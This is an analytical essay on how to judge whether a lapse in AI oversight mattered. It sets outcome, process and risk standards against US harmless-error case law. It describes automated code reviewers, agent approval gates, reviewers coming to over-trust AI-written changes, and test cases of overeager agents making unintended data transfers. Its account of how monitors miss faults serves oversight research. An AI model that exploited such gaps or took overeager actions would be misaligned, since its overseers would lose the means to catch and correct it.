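# Counterfactual harm standards for judging whether an AI oversight failure mattered

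## The question and the counterfactual test

When an AI system acts on its own, another program or a person usually checks what it does and can stop it. An *oversight lapse* is a failure by that program or person to do the check or to notice what the check should have shown.

Suppose a software company has an AI agent that writes code and an automated monitor that checks every change before it goes live. The monitor approves a faulty change. The fault might corrupt customers' records, or a later test might catch it the same afternoon. Staff might also have long been ignoring the monitor, in which case a warning would have changed nothing. Whoever deals with the lapse will ask whether it mattered, and people can mean quite different things by that question.

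Under an *outcome standard*, a lapse counts only if it made the outcome worse. Applying this standard requires a *counterfactual test* (a "but-for" test in law) of whether the outcome would have been different without the lapse. Under a *process standard*, a lapse counts if someone failed to do a required check properly, whatever followed, so the test isn't needed. Under a *risk standard*, a lapse counts in proportion to how much it raised the chance of harm, whether or not harm followed. This standard is still counterfactual, because it compares the chance of harm with and without the lapse, but it doesn't require deciding what would have happened in a single case.

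### What the checks consist of

OpenAI's arrangements for Codex, its coding agent, include an automated reviewer that reads every code change proposed inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer as one layer among several, alongside monitors that read a model's written reasoning, actions and internal activations. The team chose to accept somewhat lower recall (the share of real faults the reviewer finds) to reduce false alarms, because engineers bypass a tool that raises too many.

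At an approval step, the agent waits for permission before taking an action that crosses a set boundary, such as a network call. The user used to give that permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the job to a second agent, partly because tired or inexpert users were approving commands they did not understand. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the boundary, and the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. It refused 90.3% of artificial test cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations.

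*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 human reviewers through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line commenting fell by 22%. The changes had not become smaller, and approval rates for human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period. The higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers missed more faults, since some of the extra approvals may have been sound, but we would expect less inspection per change if reviewers were becoming careless.

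With this many layers, most misses by any single layer probably do no damage. A failure that could have caused harm but did not, because of another safeguard or luck, is a *near miss*. Much of the disagreement between the standards is about how to treat near misses.

### Harm as a comparison

The outcome standard borrows its idea of harm from philosophy. On the counterfactual comparative account, as Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it, an event is harmful overall for someone if it makes things go worse for them, on the whole, than they otherwise would have gone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a quantity that one can calculate:

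$$h(a,x,y;M)=\int_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y;M)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $x$ the circumstances, and $y$ the outcome. $\bar a$ is the default action used for comparison, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced, and $y^*$ runs over the possible values of that outcome. $U$ measures how well off the affected person is. $M$ is a causal model that gives the probability $P$ of each alternative outcome, given everything that happened. The $\max$ keeps only the alternatives in which the person would have been better off. So $h$ is the average amount by which the person lost out compared with the default, weighted by the probability of each alternative.

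In their medical example, half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated. The formula needs a causal model because the two treatments cannot be distinguished by survival rates alone.

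In this example, the formula's result also depends on when it is applied. Before anyone takes treatment 2, the expected harm is 0.1 per patient, and the risk standard uses this kind of estimate. Once a particular patient has died of the treatment, the harm is 0.5, the probability that this patient would have lived untreated. The outcome standard uses this kind of after-the-fact figure.

Philosophers do not agree on the counterfactual account of harm. One old difficulty is an event that prevents another, equally bad one. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group was about to kill everyone there. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them. The paper's definition of causation handles this case by changing the event while holding some other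 facts as they actually were (here, that the rebels killed no one). Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that the problem goes deeper, because in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. If he is right, there is no hidden fact behind a probability of 0.5 for the dead patient, so the number does not measure ignorance of one. One can still calculate with the number, but it becomes harder to say that this particular patient's death was avoidable.

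### Compared with what?

The measured harm can depend on the default action $\bar a$, which the formula does not specify. Suppose a doctor gives a patient no treatment. If the default is also no treatment, the harm is zero by construction. If the default is treatment 1, the harm is 0.3, because half of untreated patients die and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those. For negligent medical decisions, Richens and colleagues take standard clinical practice as the natural default.

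An oversight lapse is like withholding treatment from a patient. If we compare a miss with having no overseer, it looks harmless, because the faulty change would have gone through anyway. To hold overseers to their duties, we therefore need to compare the miss with what the overseer should have done.

The no-overseer baseline is useful for asking whether installing the monitor was a good idea. The answer need not favour the monitor, because people may check less carefully when they believe something else is checking. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers worried that over-reliance on AI makes review shallower. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The experts found more minor faults but no more of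 the serious ones, and they saved no time. One therefore cannot assume that the humans would have behaved the same way without the AI reviews, though the study does not show that the reviews made anything worse.

"What the overseer should have done" is also ambiguous. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but sometimes overlooks an operable tumour. A patient dies after such a miss. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system is the best available policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default, which their definition leaves open on purpose. The same dispute can arise over OpenAI's code reviewer, because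 its designers deliberately gave up some recall. Every miss is a lapse if the default is to flag every real fault, but if the default is to run a reviewer tuned this way, some of the misses are an accepted result of building a tool that engineers will actually use.

### A hundred missed changes

Some invented numbers make the differences easier to see. A monitor misses 100 faulty changes. A later test stops 90 of them, and the other 10 go live and do damage. In the past, staff have acted on 60% of the monitor's warnings. In the baseline, the monitor flags all 100 changes, as it should have.

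Of the 10 harms, about 6 were avoidable (10 × 0.6). In the other 4 or so, the staff would have ignored the warning and the damage would have happened anyway. No one can tell which harms were avoidable, because the staff never got the warnings. The 6 is also an average, and if the cases are independent, the true number has about a 90% chance of being between 4 and 8.

At the time of the miss, each faulty change had a 10% chance of getting past the test, and a warning would have had a 60% chance of preventing the damage. So each miss carried a 6% chance of avoidable damage.

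The process standard counts 100 lapses, and the outcome standard counts about 6. The risk standard counts each of the 100 lapses at 6%, which also adds up to 6. It spreads that total evenly across the lapses, while the outcome standard assigns all of it to the 10 changes that did damage and none to the 90 near misses.

The outcome figure becomes less stable if someone has to answer yes or no in each case. A judge who asks whether a warning would *more likely than not* have prevented the damage must say yes for all 10, because the 60% response rate is more than half. If the response rate were 40%, the same judge would say no for all 10, even though the expected number of avoidable harms would fall only from 6 to 4.

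The result depends on the 60% response rate, and real figures of that kind are hard to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46% of their reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex led the author to alter the code, against 53% for human-written changes. A 46% response rate would give 4.6 avoidable harms. But those comments include false alarms and trivial points that authors were right to ignore, so the response rate for warnings about serious faults is probably higher. On the other hand, the 10 faults that got past the test may have been the subtle ones, and staff may find warnings about subtle faults less convincing. If they would have acted on only 30% of those warnings, the number of avoidable harms falls to 3, even with an overall response rate of 60%.

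The risk from a miss also depends on safeguards independent of the monitor. If the later test had stopped only 50 of the 100 changes, each miss would have carried a 30% chance of avoidable damage, even though the monitor performed exactly as before. There would still be 100 lapses under the process standard.

### Blame, undoing and repair

Arguments about whether a lapse "mattered" often mix three decisions: whether to blame someone, whether to undo what the lapse let through, and whether to fix the procedure. A real case helps to separate them. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a change to its coding product that was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), a bug repeated the clearing at every turn for the rest of the session, which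 made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause. Its engineers then reran the automated review on the faulty change, with access to all the code needed for full context. The newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 without needing a counterfactual, because the code was faulty and easy to correct, regardless of who should have noticed. It becomes important to ask what difference a lapse made when the result is hard to undo, as when a company would have to retrain a model or a court would have to repeat a trial.

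The re-run was valuable for repairing the procedure. It suggested that a better model with more context would flag this sort of bug, and Anthropic began giving its automated reviewer access to more repositories. Repair concerns future changes, so the risk standard suits it best, and the harms that the outcome standard disregards matter here too. In the invented example, a perfect monitor would still leave about 4 of the 10 harms in place because staff ignore two warnings in five, which is a separate defect.

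Blame is a separate question, which depends on what the original reviewers could see at the time and whether they did the check they were supposed to do. If a newer model later finds a bug with access to more code, that is poor evidence that the reviewers were careless. Luck should count for little. If 100 different people had each carelessly approved one of the 100 faulty changes, the 10 whose changes did damage would have behaved no worse than the 90 whose changes were caught by a later test.

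Courts have to separate these decisions whenever they find a legal error in a trial that ended in a conviction. Criminal appeals are the richest record of judges asking the counterfactual question. Anyone convicted of a crime in the United States may appeal as a matter of right (Wetmore 2026, *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity*), and judges then assess errors on the trial record alone. Under the harmless-error rule, they let a verdict stand if the error made no difference. Landes and Posner called this "probably the most cited rule in modern criminal appeals" (quoted in Edwards 2024, *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors*).

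## Chapman v. California: when a court may call an error harmless

Early American appeal judges seldom considered whether an error had mattered. Worried about harsh criminal penalties, most of them followed an English rule that required a new trial for any error of substance, as Justice Harlan recounted in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chapman v. California* (1967). The federal appeals judge Harry Edwards recalls in *To Err Is Human, but Not Always Harmless* (1995) that Missouri's highest court threw out a rape conviction in 1908 over one missing word. The indictment read "against the peace and dignity of state", and the state constitution required "of the state".

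According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), criminal trials in many places had become "a game for sowing reversible error in the record", in which defence lawyers could win a reversal and the two sides then repeated the contest at a new trial. Reformers, including William Howard Taft and the legal scholars John Wigmore and Roscoe Pound, campaigned for change. California's voters adopted a harmless-error rule in 1911. In 1919 Congress told federal appeal courts to disregard technical errors "which do not affect the substantial rights of the parties", and by 1967 all 50 states had a similar rule.

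Congress did not define "substantial rights", but a House committee did explain who should bear the burden of proof. Someone complaining of a technical error had to show that it had hurt them. If the error was of a kind that naturally does harm, the side defending the verdict had to show that it had done none.

*Kotteakos* became the standard guide to the statute. Simon Brown, a broker, had helped people obtain government-insured housing loans with false applications. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but their evidence showed at least eight separate ones, with only Brown in common. The trial judge still told the jurors that there was one conspiracy and that they could count any member's acts against all the others. An appeals court let the convictions stand, partly because guilt was "so manifest".

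The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Rutledge wrote that appeal judges should consider "the impact of the thing done wrong on the minds of other men", rather than decide guilt themselves or guess whether a second jury would convict. They should let the verdict stand if they are sure that the error had little or no influence on the jury, and overturn it if they have "grave doubt" about that.

Justice Douglas dissented, using a counterfactual argument from the appeals court. He reasoned that jurors who believed these men had conspired with Brown and a crowd of strangers must have believed they had conspired with Brown, so a correct instruction would have produced the same verdict. The argument is good but incomplete, because Brown was a witness against them, and the jurors may have believed him partly because they had heard about so many other frauds. The appeals court had noticed this possibility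 and decided it did not justify a reversal.

### What the Court decided in Chapman

For twenty years after *Kotteakos*, lawyers widely assumed that a violation of the Constitution could never be harmless. *Chapman* ended that assumption.

Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale stood trial in California for robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender. Neither testified. At the time, the state's constitution allowed a prosecutor to comment on a defendant's silence, and this prosecutor did so throughout. He asked who had fired the shots, why the pair had used a false name at a motel, and what one of Chapman's letters meant. Each time, he reminded the jurors that the only two people who could explain had chosen not to. The judge told the jurors that they could hold the silence against the defendants. Chapman received a life sentence and Teale a death sentence.

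Shortly after the trial, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Griffin v. California* that comments like these penalise people for using their constitutional right not to testify. California's highest court accepted that the prosecutor had violated this right but upheld the convictions because it saw no "miscarriage of justice". It called the proof of Teale's guilt overwhelming.

The defendants then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hold that every constitutional error requires a reversal. Justice Black, writing for the majority, refused. The harmless-error statutes made no exception for constitutional errors, and he thought they usefully protected convictions from small errors unlikely to have changed the result. But he also saw that such rules could be very unfair when forbidden evidence or argument reaches the jury in a close case. The Court therefore required the state, as the party that benefited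 from the error, to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. Black left a few errors outside the rule, such as trying someone before a biased judge or without a lawyer. Lawyers now call these *structural errors*, and they lead to reversal without any inquiry into their effect. Black also exempted the use of a coerced confession, but in 1991 the Court decided that even this error can be harmless.

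The Supreme Court reversed both defendants' convictions because California could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the prosecutor's comments on their silence had not contributed to the verdicts. Justice Black wrote that the circumstantial evidence was reasonably strong, but that honest jurors might very well have acquitted without the comments.

Harlan's dissent depended on comparing the trial with one in which the defendants were still silent but the prosecutor did not comment on it. He thought the comments added little, because the jurors would have noticed the silence whatever the prosecutor said, given evidence that needed explaining, such as blood matching the victim's on Chapman's shoes. He seems to have chosen the right baseline, but his estimate of the effect is more doubtful. He relied partly on the California court's point that Chapman's defence concerned her mental state,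 which the comments had not addressed. Yet the excerpts printed with the majority opinion include a passage in which the prosecutor ridiculed her claimed amnesia and told the jurors that real evidence of it "would have to come from her lips".

Justice Stewart agreed with the result but wanted automatic reversal for errors of this type. He wrote that the Court was "hardly qualified to discharge" the task of working out how far a comment had swayed a particular jury, and that automatic reversal would do the most to stop prosecutors from making such comments.

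### Who must prove what

The burden of proof can matter as much as the question. In the earlier example of the missed faulty changes, a judge who used a more-likely-than-not test blamed the monitor for all 10 harms if staff acted on 60% of warnings, and for none if they acted on 40%. Under a rule like *Chapman*'s, the company would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the staff would have ignored the warning. It would fail at either rate, and probably at 10% too, because the rule counts uncertainty about what the staff would have done against the company.

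In *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court relaxed the burden for one large group of cases, habeas corpus petitions from state prisoners. In these cases, a prisoner who has lost his ordinary appeals in state court asks a federal court to decide whether the state is holding him unlawfully. Brecht had admitted shooting his brother-in-law but testified that it was an accident. The prosecutor pointed out that Brecht had told nobody this before the trial. The prosecutor could fairly comment on Brecht's silence just after the shooting, when he met several people and never mentioned an accident. But it was unconstitutional to comment on his silence after officials had warned him of his right to remain silent, because the warning implies that silence will carry no penalty.

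The improper remarks filled less than two pages of a 900-page transcript. A Wisconsin appeals court set the conviction aside, the state's supreme court restored it, a federal district court set it aside again, and a federal appeals court restored it again. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that each court had disagreed with the one before about whether the error was harmless. Some of the disagreement arose because the courts did not all use the same test. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court and the federal district court both applied *Chapman* to the same record and reached opposite conclusions. The state judges stressed how brief the remarks were, while the federal judge stressed that the whole defence depended on whether the jurors believed Brecht.

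The Supreme Court ruled against him by one vote. It held that federal judges in habeas cases should use the *Kotteakos* test, under which an error counts only if it had a "substantial and injurious effect or influence" on the verdict. The majority also wrote that prisoners must establish "actual prejudice", which seemed to mean that any doubt would count against the prisoner. Two years later, in *O'Neal v. McAninch*, the Court corrected this by holding that a judge in grave doubt must rule for the prisoner. Chappell's *SCOTUS Adds Extra Obstacle to Federal Habeas Relief for State Prisoners* reports that in April 2022 the Court made habeas relief harder to win by holding that a prisoner who passes the *Brecht* test must also satisfy a separate federal statute, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act.

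Soon after *Brecht*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993) that giving jurors an unconstitutional definition of reasonable doubt can never be harmless, however strong the evidence. The defendant was facing execution for murder, and Louisiana's highest court had called the error harmless. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that jurors who used the wrong definition had not found him guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, so an appeal court had no valid verdict whose causes it could examine.

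| Case | Type of error | What the judge must decide | Who loses in case of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kotteakos* | Ordinary legal error, on appeal from a federal trial | Whether the error substantially influenced the verdict | The government, if the doubt is grave (the defendant, if the error is merely technical) |
| *Chapman* | Constitutional error, on ordinary appeal | Whether the error contributed to the verdict | The state, if the doubt is reasonable |
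| *Brecht* | Constitutional error in a state trial, on habeas | Whether the error substantially influenced the verdict | The state, if the doubt is grave (since *O'Neal*) |
| *Sullivan* | Faulty definition of reasonable doubt | Nothing about its effect | The state always loses |

The differences may be smaller in practice than in theory. Harlan called the line between a probable and a possible effect "essentially esoteric", and Edwards, who had to apply both tests, found it hard to see any material difference between *Kotteakos* and *Chapman*. The burden shifts much further when prejudice is part of the violation itself. For example, a defendant who claims that their lawyer was incompetent must prove a reasonable probability that the result would otherwise have been different.

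### One trial, two tests

Judges can apply these rules in two quite different ways. They can consider whether the error influenced the jury's actual verdict (the *effect-on-the-verdict test*) or whether the remaining evidence proves guilt anyway (the *guilt-based test*).

Edwards, who gave the tests these names, invented a trial in which they lead to different results. Someone shoots the owner of a convenience store, and two customers tell the police that it was Joe Didit, a well-known local thug. Didit refuses to talk, an officer beats him, and about two hours later he confesses. One customer testifies that, from about thirty feet away, he clearly saw Didit fire, and the other that she recognised his voice. A third witness saw Didit running down a nearby street, and a fourth had seen him two days earlier with what looked like a gun of the right calibre. A video shows a man from behind who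 looks very like him. The judge wrongly lets the jury hear the confession too, and the jury convicts within two hours.

The conviction stands under the guilt-based test, because there is ample evidence without the confession, but is overturned under the effect-on-the-verdict test, because few things influence jurors as much as a confession. The rest of the evidence looks strong in a transcript, but appeal judges never saw the witnesses. The jurors may have thought that the eyewitness was lying and given little weight to a video that didn't show a face.

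Both tests differ from the counterfactual test, which concerns whether this jury would have convicted without the confession. Suppose a judge is sure that Didit is guilty, and thinks there was a 97% chance that the jury would have convicted without the confession and a 70% chance that the jurors relied on it. The guilt-based test then favours the state. The effect-on-the-verdict test favours Didit, because the confession probably contributed to the verdict, even though the verdict would probably have been the same without it. The outcome of the counterfactual test depends on whether a 3% chance that the error changed the result is a reasonable doubt, and judges could reasonably disagree about that.

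In *Sullivan*, Justice Scalia made this difference explicit. He wrote that the verdict actually given must be "surely unattributable to the error", even if a jury would surely have convicted in a trial without it. Black was less careful in *Chapman*. His rule concerns whether the comments contributed to the verdict, but he reversed because the jurors might have acquitted without them. An error that might have changed the verdict might also have contributed to it, so the distinction did not affect the outcome in that case. It matters in cases like Didit's, where the other evidence is strong.

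Edwards asked 53 criminal appeals professionals how they would decide Didit's case, and quoted the *Chapman* standard in the question. Twenty-eight voted to uphold the conviction and 25 to reverse. Nine of the 11 judges and 18 of the 25 prosecutors voted to uphold, but only one of the 17 public defenders did. Those who upheld mostly cited the overwhelming evidence, and those who reversed mostly cited the influence of a confession. Edwards asked for first reactions, without research or discussion, so we can't infer from the figures how a panel of judges would rule after hearing argument. But they suggest that the strict wording of *Chapman* does not determine which test a judge will use.

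A similar choice arises when an AI monitor skips a check and an engineer then approves the change. A later reviewer can try to determine whether the engineer relied on the monitor, or can read the code and decide whether it deserved approval. Reading the code is much easier, but it doesn't show why the engineer approved the change.

### The drift towards judging guilt

The California judge Roger Traynor, in his 1970 book *The Riddle of Harmless Error*, argued that appeal judges should judge an error only by its effect on the verdict. If an error influenced the jury, the defendant did not get the jury trial he was entitled to, however guilty he looks. Traynor also wrote that judges go wrong by reading only the evidence that supports the verdict and assuming that the jurors believed all of it, which makes most errors look harmless.

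By 1995, Edwards believed this had become routine, including on his own court. He dates the change to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harrington v. California* (1969), two years after *Chapman*. Four men were tried together, and the jury heard confessions from three of them. The fourth man could not cross-examine two of those three. The majority found the error harmless because the other evidence against him was overwhelming. It said it was reaffirming *Chapman*, but three dissenters thought it had replaced Black's question with a different one. In 1986 the Court wrote that if the trial record establishes guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, "the interest in fairness has been satisfied".

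Edwards's figures are suggestive at best. The phrase "harmless error" appeared in 0.79% of reported federal appeals decisions in 1966, the year before *Chapman*, 2.09% in 1969, and 1.42% in 1994. The percentages include civil cases and decisions in which the court found the error harmful, and they leave out unpublished rulings. *Chapman* also gave judges a new class of errors to discuss, so some increase was inevitable.

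Edwards cites an informal survey by Gregory Mitchell of federal decisions after 1992. Judges found the error harmless in all 20 cases where they relied on overwhelming evidence of guilt, but in only one of the 17 where they considered whether the error had contributed to the verdict. This doesn't show that the choice of test caused the difference. Judges who had already decided to uphold a conviction may have called the evidence overwhelming to justify their decision, and the evidence may have been stronger in the 20 cases where they relied on it.

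Edwards attributes the drift mostly to working conditions. Filings in the federal appeals courts rose from 13,694 in 1972 to 43,481 in 1992, there was strong public pressure to convict drug offenders, and retrying someone who is plainly guilty feels like a waste. He also thinks the effect-on-the-verdict test is hard to follow even for a judge who wants to. The judge must read all the evidence to estimate how an error affected the jury, and by then has an opinion about guilt that is difficult to set aside. *Sullivan* and *O'Neal* gave him hope that the Supreme Court was returning to Traynor's view. Yet within months of *O'Neal*, another federal appeals court cited that decision and still held a coerced confession harmless, mainly because the other evidence was overwhelming.

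### Making and enforcing the rules

Harmless-error review may also weaken the rules it is meant to apply. Trial judges and police learn what the law requires from appeal decisions, but an appeals court can avoid deciding whether anyone broke a rule by declaring that any error would have been harmless. In a Michigan case that Edwards describes, police searching a house handcuffed the occupants, made them lie face down and covered their heads with a sheet. About twenty minutes later, an officer asked who owned a gun, and one man said it was his. The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that the police had coerced this answer. It then found the error harmless because the man had later confessed voluntarily and in more detail. After the ruling, officers still did not know whether they were allowed to question people this way.

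The other worry is that police and prosecutors have less reason to follow the rules if a court can call their error harmless and let the conviction stand. Edwards expected the officers in the Michigan case to behave the same way in future. Traynor thought that if appeal judges reversed whenever they were in doubt, trial judges and lawyers would take more care to avoid errors, and fewer appeals would eventually be needed.

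That prediction about incentives is plausible, but Edwards has no data on how police or prosecutors respond to reversals. In *Brecht* the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that a stricter test on habeas would add much deterrence, and judged that the drawbacks would outweigh it. Habeas cases come years after the trial, when a reversal is a remote threat, so the Court's argument is weaker against Traynor's proposal for ordinary appeals.

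Stricter reversal rules could also backfire. Edwards reports that appeal judges sometimes save a conviction by narrowing the rule the defendant relies on, so that no error occurred. If they could not call errors harmless, they might do this more often, and the narrower rule would apply to everyone. A company that had to shut down an AI system after every missed check would have a similar reason to require fewer checks.

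Lawyers also learn to define the outcome narrowly. In one of Edwards's own cases, a trial judge had wrongly rejected a guilty plea, and the defendant ended up with three additional convictions and a $3,500 forfeiture. The government argued that the error was harmless because the prison term was the same as under the plea agreement. The court disagreed. Anyone who applies an outcome standard has to decide which outcomes to include.

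### Is a harmless violation still a violation?

When a court finds a constitutional error harmless, it is unclear whether the state violated the defendant's rights without consequence or did not violate them at all. Greabe (2016), in *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited*, points out that the Court in *Chapman* never explained the legal status of its rule. On the usual view, the violation is complete when the jury hears the forbidden evidence, and harmlessness affects only the remedy.

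Daniel Epps rejected this view in a 2018 article, *Harmless Errors and Substantial Rights*. He argues that if harmlessness is only about remedies, it is unclear why the U.S. Supreme Court may impose its test on state courts, or why a court could not deny someone a jury and then uphold the conviction because he is obviously guilty. Epps makes the effect of the error part of the right. He reads the constitutional right to confront witnesses as a right not to be *convicted* on the statements of people the defendant could not question. On this reading, there is no violation if such a statement reaches the jury but contributes nothing to the verdict.

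Greabe replied that this would cause trouble outside appeals, and Epps responded to his objections in *The Right Approach to Harmless Error*. Epps concedes that the hardest one is about the trial itself. If a forbidden statement violates no right until it contributes to a conviction, why may a trial judge exclude it without first finding that it would do harm? Epps answers that no judge could be confident halfway through a trial that the statement will prove harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, so the judge should keep it out. This is a good answer, but it brings back much of what Epps's theory removes. During the trial, the judge has to follow a procedural rule because the information needed to judge effects does not exist yet. An engineer deciding whether to run a required check on an AI system is in the same position.

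Greabe also objected that a single right would have two definitions, since judges use *Chapman* on appeal and *Brecht* on habeas. Epps replies that the right stays the same and only the test for enforcing it varies, as already happens with free speech. He adds that both he and Greabe think *Brecht* was wrong anyway.

Greabe's last objection is a hypothetical in which Congress finds that prosecutors in some states regularly use forbidden evidence, and wants to let people who are later exonerated sue them. Under Epps's theory, Congress might be unable to include cases in which the evidence had no effect. Epps doubts that this matters, and asks what the point would be of making officials pay if the evidence made no difference. One possible answer, based on Traynor's argument, is deterrence. Prosecutors cannot be sure that the forbidden evidence they use will be harmless, and if only the harmful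 cases carry a penalty, the penalty may be too small or too rare to stop the practice.

Epps thinks courts currently announce generous rights and then quietly weaken them by finding violations harmless, and he does not want to make things easier for the state. If harmlessness were part of the right's definition, judges who applied it too freely would have to admit that they were narrowing the right itself. That might make them more careful, or they might narrow the right openly.

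### Finality, cost and public confidence

Defenders of harmless-error review start from the fact that few trials are free of error. Even Edwards accepts this, and says he has often, and rightly, found errors harmless. In *United States v. Hasting* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court told appeal judges they had a duty to ignore harmless errors, "including most constitutional violations".

In *Brecht*, the U.S. Supreme Court majority wanted a looser test on habeas than on a first appeal because the problems with overturning a conviction grow with time. A second trial takes time and money from everyone involved. Memories fade and witnesses move away, so a guilty person may go free. States also have an interest in treating a conviction as final once it has survived their own appeals.

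The argument from public confidence is that people respect courts for convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, and lose that respect when a court frees someone over an immaterial mistake. This argument fits the Missouri case of 1908 well but is much weaker for a coerced confession. In Didit's case, people might be as disturbed to learn that the beating had no consequences as that a murderer was getting a new trial.

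These are good reasons to have a harmless-error rule, but the effect-on-the-verdict test would already preserve the convictions in cases like Missouri's, since a missing "the" didn't sway any juror. The guilt-based test preserves many more convictions, and its defenders must also assume that judges can reliably tell from a transcript who is guilty. Later exonerations offer one way to check that assumption.

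## Arizona v. Fulminante: can a reviewer tell what an error changed?

To call an error harmless, a judge has to imagine the trial without it. *Chapman* had made an exception for coerced confessions. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court removed that exception.

In September 1982 someone shot Oreste Fulminante's 11-year-old stepdaughter and left her body in the desert east of Mesa, Arizona. The police suspected him but lacked the evidence to charge him. He later went to a federal prison in New York for an unrelated firearms offence and there befriended Anthony Sarivola, a paid FBI informant posing as a gangster. Other inmates had heard that Fulminante had killed a child and were treating him roughly. Sarivola offered to protect him if he told the truth, and Fulminante described the murder. Six months later, on the day he left prison, he allegedly confessed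 again to Sarivola's fiancée, Donna, whom he had never met.

An Arizona jury heard both confessions and convicted Fulminante, who was sentenced to death. The state's highest court held that Sarivola had coerced the first confession but that admitting it was harmless, because the second confession was admissible and gave the jury much the same evidence. On reconsideration, the court concluded that federal precedent did not let it treat the admission of a coerced confession as harmless, and it ordered a new trial.

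The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that order, although no justice was in the majority on all three questions it had to decide.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Had Sarivola coerced the confession? | Yes: White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens, Scalia | No: Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy, Souter |
| Can a coerced confession ever be harmless? | Yes: Rehnquist, O'Connor, Scalia, Kennedy, Souter | No: White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens |
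| Had Arizona proved that this one was harmless? | No: White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens, Kennedy | Yes: Rehnquist, O'Connor, Scalia (Souter took no position) |

Justice Kennedy did not think Sarivola had coerced Fulminante's confession. He accepted the majority's finding of coercion so that the Arizona courts would have a clear instruction in a death-penalty case, and then voted that the error was not harmless. If he had voted according to his own view of the facts, Fulminante would probably have lost five to four.

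### Trial errors and structural errors

Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote the part of the decision that allowed harmless-error review. He defined a *trial error* as one that happens while the two sides are presenting their case to the jury. Such an error can be "quantitatively assessed" because a reviewing judge can weigh it against the other evidence. A *structural error*, such as a biased judge or the lack of a defense lawyer, affects the framework of the whole trial, so the reviewing judge has nothing unaffected to weigh it against. Rehnquist classified admitting a coerced confession as a trial error because a confession is one piece of evidence among others.

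Justice White thought the line between trial errors and structural errors was artificial. A court may excuse a judge's failure to tell jurors to presume the defendant innocent as harmless, but not a failure to tell them about reasonable doubt. Both errors happen at the same stage of the trial, so the stage can't explain the difference. White also pointed out that no one can know how much weight a jury gave to a confession. If an error is structural because no one can measure its effect, then admitting a coerced confession should be structural too.

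Rehnquist replied that if a confession is devastating in a particular case, a court will find that it did harm. This is a fair answer if judges can recognise such cases from a transcript, but White doubted that they could.

White also objected on grounds that do not depend on measuring the error's effect. He argued that the state must prove guilt without forcing the proof out of the accused, and that it breaks this rule by coercing a confession, even if the confession is true and the other evidence is ample. Because this is a process standard, no finding about the verdict could have answered his objection.

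The Court later accepted that structural errors do not all have the same rationale. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), Justice Kennedy gave three reasons for exempting an error from harmless-error review, and noted that more than one can apply to the same error:

- The right may protect something other than the accuracy of the verdict. Defendants may insist on conducting their own defence, although this usually makes a conviction more likely. It would make no sense to ask whether a judge who refused had hurt their chances.
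- The effect may be too hard to measure. When a court wrongly denies a defendant the lawyer he wanted to hire, nobody can work out how that lawyer would have run the case. The government would almost never manage to prove the error harmless, so letting it try is a waste of effort.
- The error may make every trial fundamentally unfair, as when a defendant who cannot afford a lawyer doesn't get one.

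In the 2006 case about the choice of lawyer, which Wetmore quotes, the Court described harmless-error review as "a speculative inquiry into what might have occurred in an alternate universe". Any counterfactual test is speculative in this way, but some errors require a reviewer to reconstruct more of the trial than others. A different lawyer might have called other witnesses or negotiated a plea, whereas a trial without one exhibit may look much like the actual trial.

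In *Weaver*, a defendant had to prove an effect that nobody could measure. Prosecutors in Boston charged Kentel Weaver, aged 16, with murdering a 15-year-old boy. Potential jurors filled the courtroom, so for two days of jury selection a court officer turned away everyone else, including Weaver's mother and her minister. This violated Weaver's right to a public trial, but his lawyer wrongly believed that the closure was lawful and didn't object.

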